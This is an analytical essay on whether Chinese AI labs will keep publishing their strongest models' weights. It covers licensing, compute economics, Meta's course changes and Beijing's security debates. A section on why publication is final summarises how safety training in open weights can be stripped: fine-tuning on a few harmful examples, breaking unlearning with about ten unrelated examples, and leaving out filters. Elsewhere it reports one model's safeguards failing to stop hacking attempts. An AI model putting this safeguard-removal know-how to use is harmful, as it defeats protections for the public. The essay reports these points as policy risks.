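# Whether Chinese AI labs will stop releasing their best models openly

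## What open release means and how China came to practise it

Since 2023 most of the leading AI companies in China have let anyone download their language models. A programmer anywhere can copy the files of a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, run it on a private or rented machine, retrain it for a new purpose and sell the result, usually without paying the company that made it. The leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. The Chinese practice spread over about two years and became the default only in early 2025. It may already be weakening, since some Chinese labs now keep their strongest models back, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that would cover the weights of large models.

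### Weights and the ways to release them

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, and afterwards they determine what it outputs for any given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on the Chinese labs (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model "open" when anyone may download, use and modify its weights. This is a weaker standard than "open source" in ordinary software, though people in the industry often use that term for these models. Developers seldom publish the training data or the training code, so an outsider can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

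The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their data and code. Chinese labs use only a few of these levels.

With API access, the lab keeps the weights, and customers' programs send requests to its servers through an application programming interface (API). Customers pay by the token, a fragment of a word. The lab can monitor what customers do, block some of them, and change or retire the model at any time.

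A lab can also publish the weights under a restrictive licence. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba limited two versions of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Such terms matter to companies with legal departments, but they do little to stop anyone willing to ignore them, because the licence doesn't change the weights themselves.

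Permissive licences drop nearly all of these conditions. The usual ones are the MIT License and Apache 2.0, software licences that allow modification and commercial resale. Apache 2.0 also grants the use of any patents involved. Some licences fall in between, such as the modified MIT License for Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Moonshot.

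Finally, a lab can open the API first and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Z.ai gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. During the interval, the lab's best model is closed, though the models just below it are open. A lab that keeps lengthening the interval could move a long way towards closure without announcing a change of policy.

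### Why publication is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot roll that model back. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The developer can release a repaired version but cannot make users install it.

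A lab can release a closed model openly at any time, but it can never take that release back. If a company or ministry decides to end open releases, the decision therefore affects only future models. Beijing's October 2026 draft reflects this by exempting technology that is already public.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A company that serves a model through an API usually adds separate programs that filter out dangerous requests and answers, but someone who runs the weights at home can leave these out. The model's training to refuse is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can prompt the model to write them. Fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) can also weaken refusals by accident, even when the data are harmless. Other methods try to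 make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards, it can post the result for everyone else to use.

The most durable defence so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A user can still give the model the missing information later.

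The largest models need a great deal of hardware to run and still more to retrain, so Tse and colleagues think that misuse of frontier open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, put its name to this account of the dangers.

### The labs and the ministries

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens. Most of what follows concerns nine of them.

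| Lab | Models | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | GLM | Company spun out of Tsinghua University, with money from big technology firms and state bodies |
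| MiniMax | MiniMax | Startup of the same generation as Moonshot |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Owner of TikTok and of one of China's most popular chatbots |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Owner of the messaging service WeChat |
| Baidu | Ernie | Search company, long the main Chinese advocate of closed models |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Intern | State-backed research institute, co-author with Concordia AI of a framework for managing frontier risks |

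Four government bodies could change what these labs do. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls exports. It and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The two ministries proposed adding more AI technologies to the catalogue in their Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The National Development and Reform Commission drafts the five-year plans and steers industrial investment. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including AI services for the Chinese public.

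A 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a tension that Beijing acknowledges but has not resolved. He adds that the government could stop companies from publishing weights by legal or other means. If so, the lack of a statute against open release is weak evidence that the state will keep allowing the practice, though it does suggest that officials have so far found the risks of each published model tolerable.

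### From Llama to DeepSeek V3

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Both events shocked Chinese developers, and labs hurried to produce their own models. Many saved time by building on Llama, a family of models whose weights the American company Meta had published, so in that sense open release in China has American origins.

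The labs were soon training their own models from scratch. Alibaba introduced its first Qwen model in April 2023. DeepSeek-V2 followed in May 2024, Qwen2 in June and Qwen2.5 in September. Official statements had favoured open source since the national AI plan of 2017, which praised it in general terms, but it is hard to find a government order behind the labs' open releases. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that high-level recognition came only after V3, when Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium.

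DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Much of the later excitement was about how little the model had cost to train. Understanding that claim requires two quantities that also come up whenever people try to compare or regulate models.

### Training compute and active parameters

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is

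training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text.

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

"In use" matters because many Chinese labs build sparse models, with a design that engineers call a mixture of experts. The model consists partly of many sub-networks, and for each token it switches on only a few of them. The parameters that do work on a given token are the active parameters. According to DeepSeek (2024), in its technical report on the model, V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives

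6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), using somewhat different assumptions, estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close enough for most purposes. If the model had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times as much.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This famous figure of under $6 million covers only the official training run, and DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and experiments. The architecture was efficient, but the figure doesn't show how much it costs to run a lab like DeepSeek.

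Sparse models are cheap to run per token for the same reason they are cheap to train, but they still need memory for every parameter, active or not. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. Although the weights of an open model are free to download, many people who choose one will therefore pay a company with the necessary hardware to run it for them.

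The distinction also matters for anyone writing a law that applies only to "large" models. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on the same text as V3 would have less than a sixth of V3's parameters but need almost three times its training compute. V3 would therefore be the larger model under a rule that counts parameters but the smaller under one that counts training FLOP.

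### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model the same size as V3. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and released the weights, a technical report and the API on the same day. It also released six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1, and explicitly allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers. API access cost $2.19 per million output tokens.

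The licence was also new. TechNode (2025) reported that DeepSeek switched from its own licence to the MIT License after finding that non-standard terms made extra work for developers. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the top free app in the American App Store. Nvidia, the chip maker, suffered the largest one-day loss of value by any company in US stock market history.

Chinese labs had published weights before R1, and permissive licences were common. But R1 was close to the best model in the world, and DeepSeek gave it away on launch day with almost no conditions. The release also showed how much this could help an obscure company. R1 was attractive because it was free, adaptable, fairly cheap to run and good enough; Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that users came because it was the best model for every job.

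The example strongly influenced competitors such as Baidu. According to Fortune (2025), Baidu was the first big Chinese technology company to launch a ChatGPT-style chatbot, but ByteDance and Moonshot overtook it in popularity, while Qwen and DeepSeek won over developers. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had been among China's loudest defenders of proprietary models. Within weeks of R1's release, Baidu promised to open its Ernie models from 30 June 2025. It then published ten variants of Ernie 4.5 under Apache 2.0, which The Decoder called a major reversal. Baidu opened only some of its flagship models, but it now felt it had to publish something, and by the end of 2025 so did most of its rivals.

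### The question

Whether this lasts depends on what Chinese labs do with frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available anywhere. A lab may keep publishing dozens of smaller models but withhold its strongest one by selling it only through an API, publishing it late or keeping it inside the company. Observers have predicted this shift since R1, but Webster noted in August 2026 that the open releases had continued.

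There are three main views of what happens next. The catch-up view is that labs publish weights while they trail and stop when they reach the frontier. The security view is that the Chinese state will end open release once models become dangerous or strategically important enough. The durability view is that labs will keep publishing even at the frontier because their reasons for doing so will persist.

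## The view that openness is a catch-up strategy that ends at the frontier

Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai released several models that customers could use only through an API. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued that month in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* that the reason was that "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money." It says Chinese labs were well behind the Americans after ChatGPT and won users and attention by giving away weaker models. But the attention did not pay for larger training runs, and the state has not covered the shortfall. ChinaTalk still expects open releases from labs that want attention for models just below the Chinese frontier, because a free model gets more notice than a closed one that nobody will pay for.

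Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open models, similarly wrote in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025) that Chinese companies probably chose open release to close the gap with American competitors and win "maximum market share in the minimum time". But he thought the practice would probably continue because Beijing had since adopted it as a national strategy. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2026), agreed with ChinaTalk that prestige doesn't cover the cost of training. She expected a mixture of open and closed releases and thought the labs were unlikely to stop open releases entirely.

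Chinese executives have endorsed the idea that openness helps labs catch up more clearly than the idea that it ends at the frontier. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, presents open release as a way to break the early lead of America's closed labs in *开源已成中国大模型的全球竞争优势* (2025), a column on open source as China's competitive advantage. He compares it to Android's contest with the iPhone. But Android stayed largely open after it became the most widely used phone system, so the comparison is at least as consistent with the view that openness will last.

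Opinion inside the labs is divided. Moonshot staff told a visitor in May 2026 that their researchers favoured open release while the marketing team wanted closed models for their stronger revenue, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. The same article quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs". Tang's reasons included national security, so his position falls between this view and the security view.

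### The calculation for one lab

The commercial argument fits in one inequality. A lab that cares about profit should publish the weights of its strongest model if

B > (C − O) + L.

C is the profit the lab would make from the model by keeping it closed, and O is the profit it would still make from selling access after publishing it. C − O is the profit on lost sales. L is the later profit the lab loses because rivals study the model and build on it. B is everything else publishing brings in: users of other products, recruits, investors and cloud customers.

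A lab can usually earn some money from a model it has released openly. The newsletter AI Proem discusses several ways to do this, including selling API tokens and customising the model for clients.

B should also include only what a lab gains by publishing its best model on top of its weaker ones, because it could publish just the weaker ones. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports an argument by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products. If smaller models bring in most of those developers, publishing the largest one adds little. Alibaba seems to have reasoned this way in April, when it promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserved the most capable versions for paying customers.

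The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars over a model's commercial life. The first two columns show the catch-up view in its simplest form.

| | Trailing lab | Leader, no equal open model | Leader, after a rival publishes an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, profit if closed | 20 | 1,000 | 320 |
| O, profit if open | 12 | 300 | 300 |
| C − O, profit on lost sales | 8 | 700 | 20 |
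| L, later loss to rivals | 2 | 200 | 10 |
| B, other benefits | 40 | 150 | 80 |
| Net gain from publishing | +30 | −750 | +50 |

The trailing lab gives up $10 million by releasing its model openly, because few people would have paid for the model and rivals learn little from it. In return, the lab gets attention worth $40 million. The leader gets more attention but gives up $900 million.

C depends on a lab's computing capacity as well as its rank, since no lab can sell more than its hardware can serve. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A company that is already turning customers away loses no sales when those customers run the model elsewhere. Even a Chinese lab at the frontier would therefore lose little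 revenue by releasing its models openly while it is short of chips.

Economists have built formal versions of the argument. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a game between the developer of a general model and a specialist company that adapts it. The developer chooses a degree of openness ω between 0 and 1, and its income before costs is

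(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × revenue from the adapted model,

where δ is the share of revenue it can negotiate for a closed model and ε is the value of the reputation it gains from an open one. A weak model needs the specialist's improvements before it earns much, and openness makes those improvements cheaper. A strong model earns well without them. As the starting model improves, the developer therefore tends towards full closure, even when reputation is worth a good deal. This is the catch-up view derived from first principles, but the game has only one developer of general models, so the customer has nowhere else to go.

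Evidence from actual releases is thinner. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future benefits, since a lab can use what outside developers have learned to improve its next model. They infer the size of these benefits by assuming that labs chose their level of openness sensibly, so their method can't show whether openness was a good investment or a costly mistake. A 2025 study by Habibi, which they cite, is closer to a direct test of the catch-up view. It found that the incentive to publish may decline as models approach the frontier.

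### What changes when a rival publishes

In the third column of the table, a rival has published a model as good as the leader's, and any cloud company can host it and sell access for little more than the cost of running it. The leader's closed model has to compete with that, so C falls from $1,000 million to $320 million, close to what the leader would earn if it published too. L shrinks because competitors already have an equally good model to study. B also shrinks, since the second lab to publish gets less attention than the first, but it no longer has to be large for publishing to be the better choice. Publishing is now better by $50 million.

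The leader has still lost most of its profit whatever it does, and it publishes because it has little left to protect. The catch-up view therefore depends on the assumption, which its supporters seldom state, that nobody else will publish an equivalent model.

Suppose now that several labs are level and all of them are closed. Say that n labs split the $1,000 million equally, that publishing would cost each one 70 per cent of its share, as it did the leader, and that L is only $20 million because equals have little to learn from each other. If B is still $150 million for the first lab to publish, publishing pays when

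150 > 700/n + 20,

which is true once n is 6 or more. Price competition among the closed labs would lower that number by shrinking the total profit. The labs also aren't identical, and only one of them has to move. The likeliest to do so is the one with the smallest sales and the greatest need for attention, and once it has published, the others are in the position of the third column. A crowded field of level labs should therefore stay open even at the frontier.

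If every strong lab kept its best model closed, each would have more sales to lose by publishing, so staying closed would become as stable as openness was. The default could then change quickly once the last lab willing to publish a top model stopped.

A lab that pulls ahead should close its best model, at least for a while, because its rivals' free models are then poor substitutes on the hardest tasks, though still good enough for routine ones. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to handle 95 per cent of companies' queries eventually, leaving 5 per cent for OpenAI or Anthropic. A technology executive quoted in the same article says closed models cost up to fifty times as much as open ones. At fifty times the price, and with queries of equal length, that 5 per cent would bring in about 72 per cent of the revenue.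 The leader's advantage lasts only until someone publishes an equally good model, so it may earn most by selling its model through an API first and publishing the weights when competitors catch up. A growing delay between API and weights would then be a sign that a lab had pulled ahead of its open rivals.

Pricing decisions in 2026 suggest that substitutes do reduce sales of closed models. In August OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes these decisions to Chinese competition. Luna had scored the same as Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, but so had a cheap closed model from Meta, so the pressure did not come from open weights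 alone. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one online marketplace in which the share of open models rose and fell with their relative price and capability, as it should if customers treat open and closed models as substitutes.

Customers don't always switch as easily as assumed in the table. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an established developer that knows a competitor will arrive later. Its customer gradually learns how to get good results from the developer's model, and some of that knowledge would be useless with another one. When this learning is weak, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and accept that the customer will leave. With somewhat more learning, the customer is worth keeping, so the developer restricts openness, because published tools and documentation would also make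 the competitor's model easier to adopt. With strong learning, the developer can open up again, though not completely, and it charges less to get the customer attached early. Openness in this theory covers documentation and tools as well as weights, and the developer collects a licence fee throughout, so the result doesn't carry over directly to free downloads. But it does mean that two equally strong labs could reasonably make different choices if one has more attached customers than the other.

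### Meta and other labs that changed course

The simple version of this view fits OpenAI well and also fits Baidu, but Meta is harder to explain. OpenAI has kept the weights of its main models closed since GPT-3, when it was ahead of nearly everyone, and in 2025 it published the gpt-oss models while keeping its flagships closed. Baidu defended closed models until its competitors overtook it.

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 and made the family's weights widely available through 2025. According to Jamison and Yu, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the main purpose was to expand market share and build an ecosystem around the company, which is the usual form of the catch-up strategy. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark without publishing its weights, parameter count or architecture. *Life After Llama* reports that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, so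 Meta closed its best model while the company was still behind.

Lost sales can't easily explain this either. Muse Spark was free in Meta's own apps, and only selected partners had API access. Meta sold no access to its models until it opened a paid API with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Perhaps Meta was protecting sales it expected to make later, or didn't want competitors to see how it had rebuilt its models. Either motive would fit the inequality, through a larger C or a larger L. But outsiders can't observe either number, so the theory can explain any closure by assuming one of them was larger, which means it doesn't predict much.

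Meta's next change of course fits this view better. On 10 August 2026 it published a family of small models called Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then Z.ai had an open model that matched Muse Spark 1.1, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the Z.ai model's successor and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. Meta therefore had little to lose by giving away a model of roughly similar ability.

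Meta kept the promise in October, but by then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price-comparison page, lists Muse Wonder as proprietary, with Meta as its only provider. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence that is free for many developers but has some commercial limits. Muse Wonder costs $20 per million output tokens, nearly five times as much as Muse Spark 1.3, the closed successor to Muse Spark 1.2.

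Alibaba's closures in April, which were ChinaTalk's main evidence, are also a problem for the simple version. Thorbecke wrote that month that open models trailed proprietary ones by about six months, and Alibaba had not reached the world frontier when it started withholding models. But it may have been near the front of its own market. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI does not serve Chinese users directly and that Anthropic estimated it had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off Chinese usage. The best model available to many Chinese customers is therefore a Chinese one, so a lab can have sales worth protecting at home while it trails abroad. A better version of the catch-up view would compare a lab's models with the best open model its customers could use instead, rather than with the world frontier.

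On 19 July 2026 Alibaba said that its next Qwen model would be open again. The Strategist says this was probably because Xi Jinping had just praised openness at a conference in Shanghai. But Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and was about to release it openly, which would have made a closed Qwen less valuable whatever Xi had said.

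## The view that the state will close the frontier for security reasons

Competition may push Chinese labs to keep releasing their best models openly, but a government order could bind all of them at once, including the small labs with the most to gain from open release. Proponents of the security view expect that Beijing will eventually want to give such an order.

Both sides can cite Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Wire China, which first published that article, wrote in its introduction that limits on open weights "may now be necessary". Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so Chinese officials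 who promise it may mean protection from accidents, enemies or both.

Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, made this argument briefly to the South China Morning Post that month. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reports that he expects open models to approach the cyber and biological risks of the leading American ones. He thinks China may then "make the same calculation as the US" and find such models too dangerous to release, especially openly. He was referring to the US calculation about one particular model.

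### Mythos and the Chinese reaction

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic used it to discover flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, including some in the operating system OpenBSD. Shen also mentions warnings that the model's reasoning could make biological weapons easier to develop. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected American organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

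Chinese organisations got no such head start. Two people familiar with government meetings told Reuters that officials in Beijing were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). State media and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, expressed similar concerns in public, and Zhou said that China needed to develop its own Mythos. Zhou has a commercial interest in raising the alarm because his company sells security to government and business customers, but the officials' private worries suggest that others shared his concern.

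The US government soon treated Mythos as a national asset too. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing Mythos and Fable, the related model for the general public. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

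Tang Jie of Z.ai predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year. If a Chinese lab builds one, Zhou will have what he wanted, but his argument doesn't settle who should be allowed to use it. Chinese defenders would want access, but whether the lab should also post the weights on Hugging Face is a separate question. Beijing might refuse to allow that for two different reasons.

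### Too dangerous to publish, or too valuable to share

Beijing might decide that the model is too dangerous to publish. It would then be worried about what attackers, including criminals inside China, could do with the model, and would want to stop people from running it without filters. A lab could still sell filtered access by API to customers abroad. It might also publish the weights later, once defenders had repaired their systems or a foreign lab had published an equally capable model.

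Beijing might instead decide that the model is too valuable to share, because China gains when others lack it. It would then want to block foreign API access as well as foreign downloads, while giving Chinese companies as much access as possible. The same reasoning could apply to a model that isn't especially good at hacking but makes laboratories or factories more productive.

Hacking ability is unusual because it loses much of its value to a state once it is public. An intelligence agency can use a flaw in foreign software only until the software's maker repairs it, and a published model would help the maker find it. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thinks this would matter a lot to the Chinese government. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he argues that open release brings diffuse benefits, such as good publicity and pressure on Western AI companies, while the harm falls on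 a security apparatus that doesn't want to hand out hacking tools. Small groups with a lot to lose often win such arguments inside governments.

In mid-2026, commerce ministry officials talked with AI companies about limiting overseas access to closed models as well as open ones. These talks fit the second reason better. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers and block them, so fear of misuse alone would give officials less cause to restrict it.

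The two reasons would also apply at different times. Beijing could decide that a model is too dangerous to release while Chinese labs still trail the Americans, because a model can be dangerous even if better ones exist. It would have less reason to consider a model too valuable to share while foreigners can buy a stronger one elsewhere. But Anthropic has kept Mythos from nearly everyone outside the United States, so a Chinese model that matched it could be valuable in most of the world even if it weren't the best.

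Some Chinese legal scholars defend open weights on security grounds. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) discusses two of them, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who warn that the owner of a closed model, even a Chinese owner, can cut off service at any time. Ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline on classified data only if they have the weights. This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to have the weights, but a lab can give them the weights without publishing them, so the state could still forbid the publication of frontier models.

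### The May 2026 roundtable

The most detailed Chinese proposal for deciding which models to close came from Chen Bing of Nankai University, who proposed three tiers of control at a meeting of legal experts in May 2026. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened the meeting, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Cheung and Wang describe the scheme somewhat differently from the Reuters report.

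| Tier | Cheung and Wang | The Straits Times (Reuters) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Basic and general-purpose technology: filing with a regulator | Basic open-source tools: a simple filing |
| Middle | Strategic and frontier technology: export controls and a security assessment | More advanced technology: a security review |
| Highest | Core technology bearing on national security: in principle not opened, or opened only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope | The most sensitive frontier models: no public release, or domestic use only |

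In Cheung and Wang's version, frontier technology belongs in the middle tier, so a lab could publish a frontier model like Kimi K3 if it passed the assessment and met the export rules. Only a model that officials also judged to be core to national security would have to stay closed. But a reader of the Reuters version could easily conclude that the experts wanted to close the frontier in general.

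Even the middle tier would be a large change. Exporters normally ask permission to sell to a particular customer in a particular country. A lab that posts weights on a public site exports them everywhere, to people it cannot identify, so officials would have to approve release to everyone or to no one. A "domestic use only" rule would be just as hard to apply to open weights, since any Chinese user could send a copy abroad. That restriction would probably mean offering an API to Chinese customers, or delivering weights under contract to a few trusted organisations.

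The proposal has no legal force. Reuters attributes the tiers to "participants", but Cheung and Wang trace them to Chen alone and describe tiered control as still under discussion among legal scholars and in the Party's media. A court was a natural host because the national intellectual property plan for 2026 names the Supreme People's Court among the bodies responsible for improving open-source rules, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court*. But the commerce ministry administers export controls. The court guides judges on AI through formal documents. It issued the first on 7 September 2026, a 24-article opinion on matters such as fault, platform liability and evidence, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

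Still, Cheung and Wang name several prominent scholars besides Chen who have argued for tiered regulation in recent years. One is Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI and wrote about governing open-source models in 2024, well before Mythos. Another, Huang Li, wants the government to keep a negative list that would bar labs from publishing any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. Most strong coding models can find some vulnerabilities, so the vulnerability criterion, read literally, would probably cover models that Chinese labs have already published.

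By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing is converging on a tiered system. That was a strong conclusion to draw from a professor's proposal, some journal articles and a media commentary, although the October draft on export controls has since made it more plausible.

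At the roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried about losing track of modified copies, but she also argued for openness, calling open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Chen's scheme could accommodate both points by leaving most models open and closing a few.

### Why Beijing has held back so far

People outside China have often predicted that the Party would end open release because dissidents could use the models to evade censorship and organise a revolt. Webster thinks this concern is unlikely to prompt the Party to act. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens has to use platforms with identity checks and surveillance, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Labs also train models to follow some political restrictions before release. Users can remove those restrictions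 with further training, but the surveillance does not depend on the model. Webster adds that discontent large enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the Party with or without AI.

He takes cyberattacks more seriously but doubts that a more capable model would be enough to change Beijing's mind. China was already very exposed to foreign hackers, and he thinks better models mostly change the form of the problem. An open release would make a decisive difference only if some attackers already had the skill, the computing power and the wish to harm China, and lacked only a better model. A senior engineer at Z.ai made a similar point to Cheung and Wang. Few people have enough computing power to threaten national security with such a model, he said, and the one actor that does, the United States, has stronger models of its own.

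This is reassuring about the American government but less so about criminals, who can rent or steal computing power and do serious damage without threatening the whole country. American and British government testers rated recent Chinese models well behind the top American ones at offensive hacking, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. Webster notes that a disaster traced to a Chinese model could also hurt China's reputation, as Covid did. Beijing might care about that even if all the victims were abroad.

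Biological risk could change leaders' minds faster. Webster suggests that a proof of concept, even a harmless one in a laboratory, could grab their attention. But they could respond without banning publication, for example by requiring labs to keep dangerous material out of the training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. He expects officials to curb open releases only when the risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

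Chinese labs now discuss these risks publicly. On 3 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen, said that open models pose security problems that closed ones don't. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (Jia, 2026), a China Youth Daily report on the discussion, adds that Liu nevertheless rejected a scheme to restrict access to models by capability. He argued that today's tests may underestimate a model and that better training methods could bring out its hidden abilities years later. He would rather rely on laws and industry norms.

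Liu's objection is a good one against any scheme that sorts models by test scores, but it could instead give a cautious official a reason to set the threshold lower. A published model may turn out to be more capable than anyone knew, and nobody can take it back.

Gao Xi, an engineer at DeepSeek, said on the same panel that openness could worsen the security problems AI causes, though closed models have them too. According to Guangming Online, DeepSeek is exploring ways to limit some of its models' abilities. A lab that released only a weakened version of its strongest model would be withholding that model, though much of the press coverage would still call the lab open.

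Beijing also has a reason to wait. Several Chinese experts told Webster that, because Chinese models still trail, the Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Chinese officials could then block the next release or allow it with specific precautions. Waiting is sensible as long as the gap lasts and the Americans' troubles become public. It doesn't protect against a danger that appears first in a Chinese model, or one that someone discovers in weights already released.

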